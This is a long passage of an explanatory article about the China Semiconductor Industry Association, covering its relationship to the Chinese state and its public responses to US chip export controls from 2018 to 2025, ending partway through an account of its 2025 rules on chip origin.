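# The China Semiconductor Industry Association and its response to US chip controls

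## What the association is and how it relates to the Chinese state

The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA, in Chinese 中国半导体行业协会) is the national trade body of China's chip companies. It was founded in 1990 and is based in Beijing. Its members design, manufacture or package chips, or supply the materials and machines used to make them. CSIA drew little notice abroad until 2018, when the United States began cutting Chinese technology companies off from American chips and chipmaking tools, and CSIA began to respond publicly. It has some features of both a members' association and an arm of a ministry, so its statements can reflect government policy as well as its members' commercial interests.

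### Chips and export controls

Making a chip takes three stages. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon. Another plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, then connects, encloses and tests them. *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021), by the German research institutes Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and MERICS, uses the industry terms "front end" for wafer fabrication and "back end" for packaging and testing.

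Many companies do only part of this work. Fabless companies design chips and pay other companies' fabs, called foundries, to make them. Other firms design chips and also run their own fabs. In *Credit Characteristics and Strengths of Leading Chip Companies*, Wang and Zhang (2024) sorted the 23 main chip companies that S&P Global rated at the end of May 2024 into 13 with their own fabs, including Intel; six fabless firms, including Nvidia; three foundries, including Taiwan's TSMC; and one packaging specialist, Amkor. In China, Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon is fabless, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest foundry, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes memory chips in its own fabs.

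Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation with a process node, such as 14 nm or 4 nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, so the chip can do more computation with the same power. Only a few firms, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese, build the machines for the newest nodes.

AI depends on those nodes because training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for drawing images, handles thousands. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI companies use, and TSMC makes Nvidia's best ones. A government that can stop the sale of GPUs, or of the machines for making them, has a way to slow another country's AI work.

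Export controls are rules that require a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or that ban the sale entirely. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only with a licence, and for many of them it presumes it will refuse. The rules can also apply to sellers outside the US. A machine made in Europe or Asia may need a US licence if it contains enough American parts or depends on American technology. Listing a Chinese chip company puts its supply of tools, software, spare parts and foreign components at risk. The company may still make and sell chips, but for a fab, losing those supplies can be nearly as serious as a ban on doing so.

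### A trade body under a ministry

CSIA was founded in 1990, according to China Daily's *CSIA holds assembly in Optics Valley* (2023). At that time the Ministry of Machinery and Electronics Industry ran the sector, and the state owned most Chinese chip plants. After several reorganisations, the sector and CSIA both came under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

Chinese associations of this type traditionally answer to two authorities. A civil affairs office registers them (for national bodies, the Ministry of Civil Affairs), and a "supervising unit" with knowledge of the industry oversees their work. CSIA's supervising unit was MIIT, which also makes policy for chip companies. The government also had a say in CSIA's foreign relations. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006) reported that CSIA's chairman, Yu Zhongyu, was still waiting for the Chinese government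 to ratify CSIA's agreement to join the World Semiconductor Council, a forum of national chip associations. The approval came quickly, and CSIA has been a member since 2006, according to the technology news site TechNode.

CSIA's general assembly of members elects its council and chair, whom English-language reports call either chairman or director. The eighth assembly met in Wuhan on 24 October 2023, and Li listed the leaders it chose in *China's semiconductor industry is facing the most significant change*. Chen Nanxiang of YMTC became chair. Zhang Li became secretary-general and CSIA's legal representative, while Wang Junjie became executive secretary-general and took over the daily work. Wei Shaojun, who also leads the IC Design Branch, became spokesperson. Each branch, such as IC Design or Packaging and Testing, brings together companies from one part of the industry.

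China Daily counted more than 350 companies at that assembly, though attendance is not the same as membership. China had about 1,380 chip design companies in 2017, according to the industry association SEMI. By June 2026 Wei put the number at about 3,900, and 87 percent of them had fewer than 100 employees, as Yicai reported in *More Than 80 Percent of Chip Design Companies Are Small or Micro Firms* (2026). Even allowing for the years between these counts, most Chinese chip companies probably did not attend the Wuhan assembly, and the companies that supply CSIA's chairs are far from typical.

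### How it differs from an American lobby

An American trade association is a private organisation that lobbies government for its members, often in public. CSIA's counterpart in Washington, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), is not supervised by any government department. In September 2025, SIA filed a submission under its own name through the government's open comment portal, after the US Trade Representative asked for public comments on how well China was keeping its World Trade Organization commitments (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). Anyone can read what SIA asked for and compare it with what the government then did.

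Chinese officials expect their associations to work for the state as well. Wang Yong (2016), in *Solidly Advancing the Separation of Industry Associations from Administrative Organs*, called them a "transmission belt" between the government's management of the economy and the companies' management of themselves. Wang was then a state councillor, one of the most senior posts in the Chinese government. On this view, an association carries its members' complaints and requests to the ministry and explains the ministry's rules and aims to its members. When Chen Nanxiang became chair, he told the new council that CSIA should represent its members' interests and demands, and Li reports that he believed it would also serve the government well.

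What CSIA tells its members is easy to observe. In April 2025 it sent them a notice, citing customs regulations, on how to declare where an imported chip comes from, Wency Chen reported in *China amends 'place of origin' in boost to local semiconductor manufacturers*. Requests to the government are harder to trace because Chinese ministries do not usually publish what associations send them.

In December 2018, CSIA also co-hosted the first Global IC Entrepreneurs Conference with MIIT's own research institute, the China Electronics Information Industry Development Research Institute (CCID). The conference was held in Shanghai alongside the industry's main trade fair. Zhu and Zhang (2018), in *The IC Industry Must Take an Open and Inclusive Attitude*, list MIIT and the Shanghai city government as the bodies "guiding" the event.

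### The separation reform

In July 2015 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that they would separate industry associations from the ministries above them, a process called *tuogou* ("unhooking" or "decoupling"). China Development Brief's *Plan to "decouple" industry associations and chambers of commerce* put the number of associations at nearly 70,000, with a first trial in about 100 of them. The separation covered organisation, functions, assets and finances, personnel, and a fifth category that included Party-building and foreign affairs. In principle, an association would no longer operate as part of a ministry, using its staff, money and delegated powers.

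The reform did not free associations from political control, and its sponsors never suggested that it would. The Ministry of Civil Affairs said at the time that it would still manage the separated associations and continue to check and evaluate their directors. Wang described stronger Party-building as the reform's top priority. Responsibility for Party work moved from the ministry to a Party body, and the association kept its Party organisation.

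CSIA had still not been separated from the government after three rounds of trials. China Daily's *Decoupling reform* (2019) reports that these trials had separated 422 national associations by June 2019, and that the government wanted the rest done by the end of 2020. The official *List of National Industry Associations and Chambers of Commerce in the Separation Reform*, which covers 795 bodies, also gives the figure of 422, so it probably dates from about the same time. It lists CSIA as number 80, under MIIT, with the note "to be decoupled".

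MIIT had 39 associations, and 30 of them had already gone through the reform, including those for software, electronic components and chipmaking equipment. The nine still waiting included CSIA and the associations for rare earths, civil explosives, communications standards and the internet. This is at most weak evidence that the ministry held on longest to associations in industries it considered strategic, because the telecommunications workers' sports association was also waiting.

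It is unclear whether MIIT completed CSIA's separation by the 2020 deadline. Separation would affect CSIA's budget and staffing rules more than its politics, because the Party's position in an association does not depend on the ministry. Beijing's *Model Charter for Social Organisations* allows a separated association to delete the passages about a supervising unit, but not the article on Party leadership. The Fujian Department of Civil Affairs' *Model Charter for Industry Associations and Chambers of Commerce* (2023), which draws on the national model, also commits an association to the Party's overall leadership and to hosting a Party organisation. It places the association under the guidance and supervision of the registration authority, the Party body in charge, and the government department for the industry. These are local templates and not CSIA's own charter, but a national association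 in a sensitive industry is unlikely to have looser terms.

Personnel ties show the association's relationship to the state more clearly. In November 2025, a Deep News report on Zhang Li's speech at the opening of a chip trade fair in Beijing identified him as both CSIA's secretary-general and the president of CCID, the ministry's research institute. He therefore held both posts five years after the deadline for separating associations from the state. CCID also does administrative work in the chip sector. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on Drawing Up the 2025 List of Chip Companies Eligible for the Additional VAT Deduction* (2025) directs companies seeking the deduction to apply through a website on CCID's domain.

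The strongest claim of Party control comes from *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its translator's note says that the Party controls all industry associations in China, so readers should take their coordinated statements as expressing the leadership's concerns. The model charters and Zhang's two posts support the general point, but they don't show who drafts a particular CSIA statement, or whether the idea for it came from the ministry, an anxious member company, or both.

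### The chairs and their companies

Zhou Zixue came to CSIA from the ministry. According to the biography *Zhou Zixue*, he started in a state-owned electronics factory and worked in three successive ministries for the industry before becoming MIIT's chief economist and finance director. In March 2015 he became chairman of SMIC, the country's largest foundry. For several years he chaired both SMIC and CSIA, which represented SMIC's competitors, customers and suppliers. He was also secretary-general of the China Information Technology Industry Federation, another of the nine MIIT associations still waiting for separation in 2019.

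Chen Nanxiang's career was in companies and laboratories. According to Yuan's *China Semiconductor Industry Association elects Chen Nanxiang as its new director*, he spent more than ten years abroad, some of them at Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, then worked for 18 years at the chipmaker CR Micro and served for a time as co-president of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. He was YMTC's chairman and acting chief executive when the association elected him in October 2023. Digitimes still identified him as CSIA's chairman two years later in *News tagged CSIA*.

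Both men's companies came under US restrictions, though at different points in their tenure.

| Chair | Company | Took up the post | Company joined the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Zixue | SMIC | Chair of SMIC from March 2015; chairing CSIA by December 2018 | December 2020 |
| Chen Nanxiang | YMTC | Chair of CSIA from October 2023 | December 2022 |

When it listed SMIC, the Commerce Department said it would apply a presumption of denial to licences for items required only for chips at 10 nm or below. Zhou was still SMIC's chairman at the time. By contrast, YMTC had already been on the Entity List for ten months when CSIA's members elected Chen, so they knowingly chose the head of a company under American restrictions. When CSIA later protested against export controls, its chair had a direct business reason to agree.

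Trade associations outside China also choose company executives as leaders, because executives have something at stake. SIA's chair in 2018 was Matt Murphy, chief executive of the American chip company Marvell, who told the Shanghai conference that China was a key market for many US firms. CSIA differs in how many of its leaders have had ties to the ministry. Zhou had them before he became chair, and Zhang Li had them while he ran the secretariat.

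### Who shaped the chip policies

The State Council issued four major policies for the chip industry between 2000 and 2020, and CSIA's members gained from all of them. This makes it reasonable to expect that CSIA lobbied, but there is little evidence that its lobbying influenced any of the four.

The policy of 2000 caused a trade dispute. According to Liu, chipmakers in China were to pay an effective value-added tax of no more than 3 percent, while imported products were taxed at 17 percent. SIA and the World Semiconductor Council complained in 2003, the US government took the matter to the World Trade Organization, and China dropped the tax break in 2004. CSIA had been in talks with the council about membership since 2001 and signed its memorandum in June 2006. The end of the dispute very likely made it easier for CSIA to join. Liu does not say that CSIA asked for the tax break or advised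 the government to drop it.

In 2011 the State Council renewed and widened its support for the industry. Its 2014 guidelines added production targets and a national investment fund, and the 2020 policy offered long income-tax exemptions to fabs working at 28 nm or finer. State bodies also wrote the detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *China's New Semiconductor Policies* cites a March 2021 implementing notice from the planning commission, MIIT, the finance ministry, and the customs and tax administrations.

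There is better evidence of consultation on a smaller, later measure. In May 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) stated in its *Call for Comments on the 2023 List of Chip Companies Eligible for the Additional VAT Deduction* (2023) that it had sought the views of leading companies and industry associations before drafting the rules, and it gave the public four more weeks to respond. It did not name the associations, but CSIA was probably among them, since it is the chip industry's association and MIIT oversees it. The document shows that associations had a way to give MIIT their views, but not what CSIA asked for or whether the rules changed as a result, and praise for a finished policy would not show either.

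The investment fund that the government set up in 2014, usually called the Big Fund, raises the same difficulty with more money at stake. Its third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in capital from 19 shareholders, and the Ministry of Finance holds 17.4 percent, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). The fund has invested in both SMIC and YMTC, so CSIA's chairs ran companies that benefited directly from the policy and had good reason to support it. But Zhou came to SMIC from the ministry's senior staff less than a year after the 2014 guidelines appeared. If he influenced the fund's creation, he probably did so as an official rather than as a chip executive.

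## Talks with American industry and protests at US sanctions, 2018 to 2023

CSIA and its American counterpart, SIA, had sat on the same international council for twelve years when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The council gave CSIA regular access to American chip executives. In 2022 CSIA asked Washington to bring the dispute over export controls to the council, although it had never dealt with such controls.

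### A seat on the World Semiconductor Council

When CSIA joined the World Semiconductor Council (WSC) in 2006, Brian Halla, chairman of the American chipmaker National Semiconductor, expected China's chip industry to benefit from taking an active part, according to UPI's *China now official member of chip council* (2006). An association can join only if its government has abolished tariffs on chips or has promised to do so quickly, according to the US Trade Representative's web page *Semiconductors*. CSIA's seat therefore depended on Chinese trade policy as well as Beijing's approval.

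The council has six members: the chip associations of China, Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei), Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Company executives lead the delegations. They approve a joint statement once a year, usually in May, and officials from the six governments consider it in the autumn at the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). The council can only make recommendations. The six associations issue the statement jointly, so each can probably keep out what it strongly opposes, and the statements tend not to name the governments they criticize. In 2019, for example, the council complained that an unnamed member of the World Trade Organization had set unexplained duties on some chips.

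The council has had most success with tariffs. Its delegation chairs urged governments to add newer chips to the Information Technology Agreement, which removes tariffs on electronics. In *Global Semiconductor Leaders Reach Agreement on Plan to Strengthen Industry*, published by PR Newswire, SIA put the saving on one type, multi-component chips, at $94 million to $188 million a year. Governments expanded the agreement in 2015. The GAMS governments had also agreed in 2006 to end duties on packages containing several chips, but China did not join at first. A version of the USTR page archived in 2012 describes continuing efforts to bring it in.

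The council wrote guidelines on subsidies, which the governments adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, support for chip companies should be transparent, should not discriminate, and should not distort trade or investment. By June 2026 the council and the governments had reviewed 42 support programmes and were discussing 12 more, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2026). The reviews produce information but no orders to change a programme. China registered the third phase of its Big Fund seven years after the guidelines were adopted.

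Under the council's encryption principles, governments should use international standards, written through open procedures, and should not shut foreign products out of the commercial encryption market.

This agenda does not include export controls. The joint statements from San Diego (World Semiconductor Council, 2018) and Xiamen (World Semiconductor Council, 2019) have no section on them, and neither does the 2026 statement. The 2026 statement comes closest, with a remark that government policies have in some cases made supply chains more vulnerable. The council's founding agreement requires its work to be consistent with the laws of each member's country, and a statement against US export rules would in practice need SIA's consent. Even with that consent, the council could not issue a licence or remove a company from the Entity List.

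### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling ZTE even off-the-shelf components and software. The law firm Wiley's alert, *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), explains that a year earlier ZTE had agreed to pay a record $1.19 billion fine to settle a case over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The settlement included a suspended ban, which the department now activated. US officials said that ZTE had rewarded the staff and managers it should have reprimanded.

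There is no known CSIA statement against the ZTE ban, which lasted 88 days. However, Caixin Global's *China Should Slash Reliance on Foreign Chips* (2018) cited CSIA information that ZTE bought as much as 40 percent of its chips and other components from American partners. This was a stronger argument for making chips in China than a protest would have been, whether or not CSIA intended it as one. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) noted that SMIC had only just mastered 28 nm production, while Intel, TSMC and Samsung were already developing 7 nm.

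The WSC met in San Diego on 24 May 2018, while the ZTE ban was in force. Zhao Haijun of SMIC led the Chinese delegation. The meeting's special topic was artificial intelligence, and one of the invited speakers came from Qualcomm, an important ZTE supplier. The joint statement does not mention ZTE.

A year later, on 16 May 2019, the Commerce Department put a much larger company, Huawei, and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences, according to EY's *Huawei and affiliates added to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List* (2019). The public Chinese reply came from Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, the ministry that supervises CSIA. He told state television that the United States had "roughly interfered" in the chip market on a groundless accusation, according to Bloomberg's *China Official Calls Ban on Huawei 'Rough' Disruption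 to Market* (2019). Again, no CSIA statement is known.

CSIA had an unusually good opportunity to make one because it hosted the WSC in Xiamen a week after the listing. The Xiamen statement is tougher on subsidies, a frequent American complaint about China, than on any US measure. The council noted "a significant increase in government actions" that broke its subsidy guidelines. SIA welcomed the result and said that global trade tensions were rising (Semiconductor Digest, 2019).

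American chipmakers were meanwhile trying to limit the damage. In the *SIA Statement on Escalation of U.S.-China Trade and Technology Tensions* (2019), SIA's chief executive John Neuffer said the association was troubled by the setback in trade talks. In an updated statement, also published by Semiconductor Digest, Neuffer said it was now clear that companies could still legally supply some items to Huawei. According to Fortune (2020), chipmakers lobbied for and won a 90-day reprieve, which Washington had renewed five times by May 2020. Huawei still fell $12 billion short of its 2019 revenue projections.

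On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department announced a further rule to stop Huawei and its suppliers from using US technology to design and make chips. A foundry outside the United States would need a licence to make Huawei's own designs on American machines. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes US restrictions on Chinese tech giant Huawei*, 2020). *US' export control 'abuse' panned* (Ouyang and Ma, 2020), which collected Chinese reactions, quoted the ministry, a trade researcher, a consultant and a deputy head of CCID, MIIT's research institute, but nobody from CSIA.

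SIA was the more outspoken of the two associations over Huawei. After the US tightened its restrictions again in August 2020, Neuffer warned that broad limits on commercial chip sales would do major damage to the American industry, SemiMedia (2020) reported. CSIA may have said less because the ministries were already speaking for the Chinese side, or because it wanted to protect its relations with American suppliers. No direct evidence supports either explanation, though CSIA's next public step fits the second.

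### The working group of March 2021

On 11 March 2021, CSIA announced that it and SIA had set up a working group on "technology and trade restrictions" after several rounds of talks. According to Phate Zhang (2021), in *China, US semiconductor associations set up working group to build trust*, each association would appoint ten member companies, and the group would meet twice a year, online in 2021 and later in person if the pandemic allowed. It would discuss export controls, supply-chain security, encryption and other trade restrictions. CSIA, which then had 774 member businesses, said the group would also explore proposals for dealing with shared concerns.

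SIA described the group much more modestly, saying it would share public information on general trade matters and was part of SIA's regular contact with chip associations around the world. SIA told the South China Morning Post that the group's purpose was not to ease export controls, according to Zhou Xin's *US and China set up semiconductor working group to ease tension*. The two accounts conflict most clearly over policy proposals. A person familiar with the group said that neither government was involved and that the group had no plans to submit recommendations, according to KrASIA's *China and US chip industries come together to discuss trade*.

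Investors preferred CSIA's version. BloombergQuint's *China Chip Industry Group Says Working With U.S. Counterpart* reported that SMIC's shares rose by as much as 12 percent in Hong Kong that day. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that they did not expect trade tensions to ease soon.

SIA's comments to the Commerce Department a month later show how little CSIA could expect from SIA. It said that controls on chip-design software and other critical tools were working, mostly because American companies were the "only viable suppliers", according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). It added that the controls would become less effective once other suppliers caught up, and that they had already encouraged China to look for alternatives. SIA recommended closer cooperation with American allies on export controls. For Chinese chipmakers, this would be worse than US controls alone because it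 would close off their other sources of supply.

Huang Shi and Dong Chao, researchers at the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, assessed the group in *Analysis of the Impact of the China-US Semiconductor Working Group* in August 2021. They saw no sign yet of substantive results, but thought the group had given the Chinese industry a short and valuable window. They also assumed that SIA, which they called semi-official, had Washington's tacit approval. SIA is independent of government, so that assumption is doubtful, but it may explain why the announcement raised such hopes in China. It is unclear whether the group kept to its timetable, and no change in US export rules can be traced to the group.

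### The October 2022 controls and CSIA's reply

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department expanded its restrictions from individual companies to a whole field of technology in China. *Interpretation of the New US Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (Wu and Wan, 2022), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes limits on advanced computing chips and products containing them, on supplies for supercomputers, and on equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also restricted US citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs make such chips, and they took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. The Commerce Department justified the rules by saying that China used these technologies to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and carry out human rights abuses. For AI, the main consequence was that Chinese laboratories and data centres could lose access to the best GPUs,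 while Chinese fabs could lose the machines needed to make substitutes.

CSIA replied six days later with the *Statement on Two New US Export Control Rules* (2022), which China Electronics News published in Chinese and in CSIA's own English translation. The association opposed what it called an arbitrary disturbance of international trade and said Washington was using national security to justify discrimination. It did not address the military argument or discuss where advanced chips in China end up.

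The claim that the rules would further harm the global supply chain came without figures, but it had some merit. Within days the US government was hurriedly giving some foreign chipmakers extensions to avert supply problems, according to Al Jazeera's *China chip industry group 'troubled' by US export curbs*. These companies had factories in China that relied on American tools. The extensions are evidence that the rules, as first written, could disrupt more than their intended targets. They also show that Washington could limit the disruption while keeping the controls.

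CSIA put more weight on trust, saying that uncertainty would damage the goodwill and cooperation the industry had built over decades. The formal cooperation has survived. SIA told its members about a GAMS meeting in Nagoya, apparently held that same autumn, which was the first in person in three years. In May 2025 CSIA hosted the WSC in Qingdao, with an American delegation present and CSIA's chair, Chen Nanxiang of the blacklisted chipmaker YMTC, presiding (World Semiconductor Council, 2025). CSIA is due to host again in Shanghai in 2027. But attendance at annual meetings is a poor measure of how much companies trust American suppliers.

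CSIA asked Washington to change course and return to the WSC and GAMS. In the Chinese text, it hoped the US government would promptly correct its "wrong practices"; in the English version, it asked the government to "adjust the course of action". The request had some substance, since governments take part in GAMS. But neither forum had authority over export controls, and moving the dispute there would have given China a say in rules that Washington regarded as a matter of its own security.

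SIA had responded on the day of the announcement. In the *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), it said it understood the national security goal and was working with members and the government on compliance. It asked the government to target the rules and apply them together with international partners, to "level the playing field" and limit unintended harm to American innovation. Both associations worried about damage to business, but SIA's request for international partners went against CSIA's interests. If Japanese and Dutch toolmakers faced the same limits, American toolmakers would lose fewer orders to them and Chinese fabs would have fewer alternative suppliers.

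### From Washington to a wider audience

In late January 2023 the press reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment. The agreement threatened to close the main gap in the American controls. CSIA published what it called a "stern statement" on 15 February. In the commentary *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*, Emily Jin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, sets CSIA's Chinese text beside its official English version and a closer translation.

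In October, CSIA had spoken of harm to trade and cooperation. It now said the agreement would do great harm to China's own chip industry, immeasurable damage to the world economy and long-term harm to consumers. It objected to any attempt to shut China out of the global industry and, unlike in October, made no requests of Washington.

| | SIA, 7 October 2022 | CSIA, 13 October 2022 | CSIA, 15 February 2023 |
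|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | US government | US government | World chip industry and academics, Chinese government, CSIA members |
| National security | Accepts the goal | Calls it a cover for discrimination | Not mentioned |
| Main request | Targeted rules, shared with partners | Change course and return to WSC and GAMS | Defend globalisation; Beijing to set protective rules and back friendly foreign firms |

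CSIA's request to Beijing was new. It asked the government to support the China business of foreign companies that defended globalisation. It did not say what should happen to the others, but a foreign supplier could read this as a hint that its access to the Chinese market might depend on its position. In the Chinese text, CSIA asked the state to provide the support, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce told its readers that such companies could expect it from the association itself.

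CSIA's English was again milder than its Chinese. In Chinese, CSIA warned that "any man-made act of tearing apart the global industrial system" would harm people's lives everywhere. In English, it said that "inappropriate intervention" by governments could disrupt the industry. Jin argues that CSIA was speaking to two audiences, rallying companies at home while appearing moderate abroad, but accepts that the translation may just have been careless. Carelessness is a little less likely because the English version of the October statement was milder in the same way.

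By the summer of 2023 Washington was considering stricter rules, and SIA had become more openly critical. On 17 July it urged the government to "refrain from further restrictions" and called on both countries to ease tensions through dialogue, Verdict reported. The Commerce Department issued the stricter rules on 17 October. They also covered the slower GPUs that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 limits. SEMI, whose members include chip equipment makers, acknowledged the security aim but warned of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" in a statement that day. CSIA's position on the 2023 update is harder to establish. Its objections from October 2022 would apply equally, but there is no good basis for saying that its tone hardened again.

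### Did the controls hurt American suppliers and consumers?

CSIA's statements of 2022 and 2023 refer to supply chains, workers and consumers worldwide. In 2019 and 2020, SIA made the more pointed argument that the controls hurt American companies. CSIA used that argument in its December 2024 statement, which CSET translated.

Some early figures support the argument. Boston Consulting Group found that leading US chipmakers reported a median fall in revenue of 4 to 9 percent in each of the three quarters after the Huawei listing, according to Ouyang and Ma. But chip sales were falling worldwide in 2019, largely because memory prices had dropped, so the listing probably accounts for only part of the decline. Huang and Dong cite the consultancy's forecast that US chip companies would lose 16 percent of their revenue if the Entity List restrictions of the time stayed in place, and 37 percent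 if Washington banned all chip sales to Chinese customers.

However, global chip sales rose about 70 percent, from $468.8 billion in 2018 to $795.6 billion in 2025, according to the World Semiconductor Council. In 2025, sales grew by 31.4 percent in the Americas and 17.9 percent in China. The controls clearly did not stop the industry from growing, but the AI boom drove much of that growth, and the figures record where chips were sold rather than which companies sold them. American suppliers could therefore have lost a good deal of Chinese business and still reported record sales. Any losses were probably uneven, since some US chipmakers had earned most of their revenue from Huawei, according to Fortune, while makers of AI chips had eager customers elsewhere.

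The best argument that US sanctions hurt consumers concerns the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021. Huang and Dong argue that Huawei responded to the sanctions by raising its stocks from about a month's supply to a year's or more, and that other companies then panicked and hoarded chips too. They cite a Goldman Sachs finding that the shortage affected 169 industries. But they also blame pandemic demand, storms, an earthquake and years of low investment in older production lines, and they do not estimate how much of the shortage was due to sanctions. The 2022 and 2023 rules mainly cover data-centre chips and factory equipment, which consumers do not buy, so any effect on consumer prices would be indirect and hard to measure.

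American suppliers' larger losses may come later. In its 2021 comments, SIA expected the controls to become less effective as other suppliers caught up. A Chinese fab that has spent years qualifying a replacement for an American machine also has little reason to switch back if Washington later relaxes the rules.

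## From protest to advice for Chinese buyers and importers, 2024 to 2026

Until late 2024, CSIA complained about US controls mainly to governments and the global chip industry. In December 2024 it also warned Chinese companies about buying American chips. In April 2025 it advised importers on a customs question that could determine whether a chip faced a 125 percent tariff.

### The warning of December 2024

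On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, 136 of them Chinese by Mobile World Live's count. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and software, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors. Until then, Chinese firms had been able to buy this memory in huge volumes, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS identifies the main targets as SMIC, practically the only Chinese company able to make advanced AI chips, and the companies that design them, such as Huawei. The Commerce Department said openly that it wanted to "impair" China's advanced chip production, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

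CSIA replied at 5:55 the next afternoon. As in October 2022, it accused Washington of breaking with the spirit of the World Semiconductor Council. This time it also warned customers that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that "relevant industries" in China would have to be careful about buying them. Its complaint was that Washington's changing rules had made supply unstable. It described no technical defect or security flaw.

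Three other national associations published statements the same day: the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM), the China Association of Communication Enterprises (CACE) and the Internet Society of China (ISC). All four advised caution about American chips, but CSET's translations show they differed on what buyers should do instead.

| Association | Advice on alternatives | Request to the Chinese government |
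|---|---|---|
| CSIA | None for buyers; urges foreign companies to become reliable suppliers | Support reliable suppliers |
| CAAM | None for buyers; invites foreign chip companies to invest in China | None |
| CACE | Work more with non-US suppliers; treat chips made in China equally, whether the maker is Chinese or foreign | Investigate supply-chain security in critical information infrastructure |
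| ISC | Work more with non-US suppliers; actively use chips made in China by Chinese or foreign firms | None |

A Reuters report, published in The Financial Express as *US chips are 'no longer safe'* (2024), said the four associations had told companies to buy locally. That matches the Internet Society's statement but overstates CSIA's. According to CSET's introduction, the advice also covered chipmaking equipment, but the translated statements limit it to chips. Chinese fabs had fewer substitutes for American machines.

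The associations very probably coordinated their statements. Reuters noted that the statements appeared shortly after one another, and they share several phrases. CSIA, CAAM and CACE said American chips were no longer safe or reliable, and CAAM, CACE and the Internet Society said the controls had shaken their industries' "trust and confidence" in American chips.

CSIA's members sell chips and can gain when Chinese customers avoid American ones. The other three groups represent industries that buy chips, yet two of them gave the stronger advice. This would make sense if officials had asked for the statements, but buyers may also have feared for their own supplies after seeing what happened to ZTE and Huawei.

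Reuters put the groups' combined membership at 6,400 companies. CAAM alone claimed more than 3,700 members at the end of 2024, so CSIA's own membership was much smaller than the total.

SIA called the coordinated appeals "unhelpful" and the claims about American chips "simply inaccurate". It repeated that export controls should be narrow and asked both governments to avoid further escalation.

China's Ministry of Commerce took a legally binding measure the same day. It stopped granting licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and related materials to the United States, TechNode reported. Tom Nunlist of the consultancy Trivium China told Reuters that this measure was much more important than the associations' warnings, which companies could treat as "soft advice".

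American suppliers still had reason to take the warnings seriously. In 2023 the Chinese government had barred the memory maker Micron from selling to key domestic industries after a cybersecurity review. In October 2024 another association, the Cybersecurity Association of China, had called for a review of Intel's products.

### Did buyers follow the advice?

There is no clear sign that CSIA's warning reduced purchases. The best figures cover analog chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage. Chinese imports of American analog chips reached a record in July 2025, up 324.9 percent from a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025). Some of that increase may have come from orders postponed during the spring tariff war. S&P Global stresses that this trade was small overall, so the record is weak evidence about purchases of processors or memory.

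At a March 2025 hearing recorded in USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025), Xu Ximing of CAAM testified that Chinese car companies treated foreign and local chips equally. Three months earlier, CAAM had advised those companies to be careful with American chips. Xu was arguing against new US tariffs, so he had reason to stress openness, but the Chinese car industry did depend on foreign chips. He said China had imported more than 90 percent of its automotive chips in 2023.

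Cao Wenjia, of the chamber for machinery and electronics traders, told the same hearing that US controls had pushed Chinese companies to change their purchasing to avoid the risk of using American chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise describes buyers who switch suppliers to guard against further restrictions, and it also cites government pressure and better Chinese products. Because buyers had these other reasons to switch, any separate effect of CSIA's advice would be hard to detect.

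### The origin notice of April 2025

China's 84 percent tariff on American goods, imposed in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, took effect on 10 April 2025. The next day the Ministry of Finance announced that the tariff would rise to 125 percent. Importers needed to know which chips counted as American, since a company might design a chip in California and have it made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia. CSIA responded with an "urgent notice" on 11 April.

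SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reproduces the notice and the regulations behind it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. When several countries take part in making a product, its origin is the country where the last "substantial transformation" took place.
2. The main test of such a transformation is a change in the product's tariff classification. For integrated circuits, this means a change in the first four digits of the code.
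3. Wafer fabrication passes the test. A blank silicon wafer prepared for electronics comes under heading 3818, while an integrated circuit comes under 8542.
4. Packaging doesn't pass, because heading 8542 covers both packaged and unpackaged chips. The origin therefore remains the country where the fab is.

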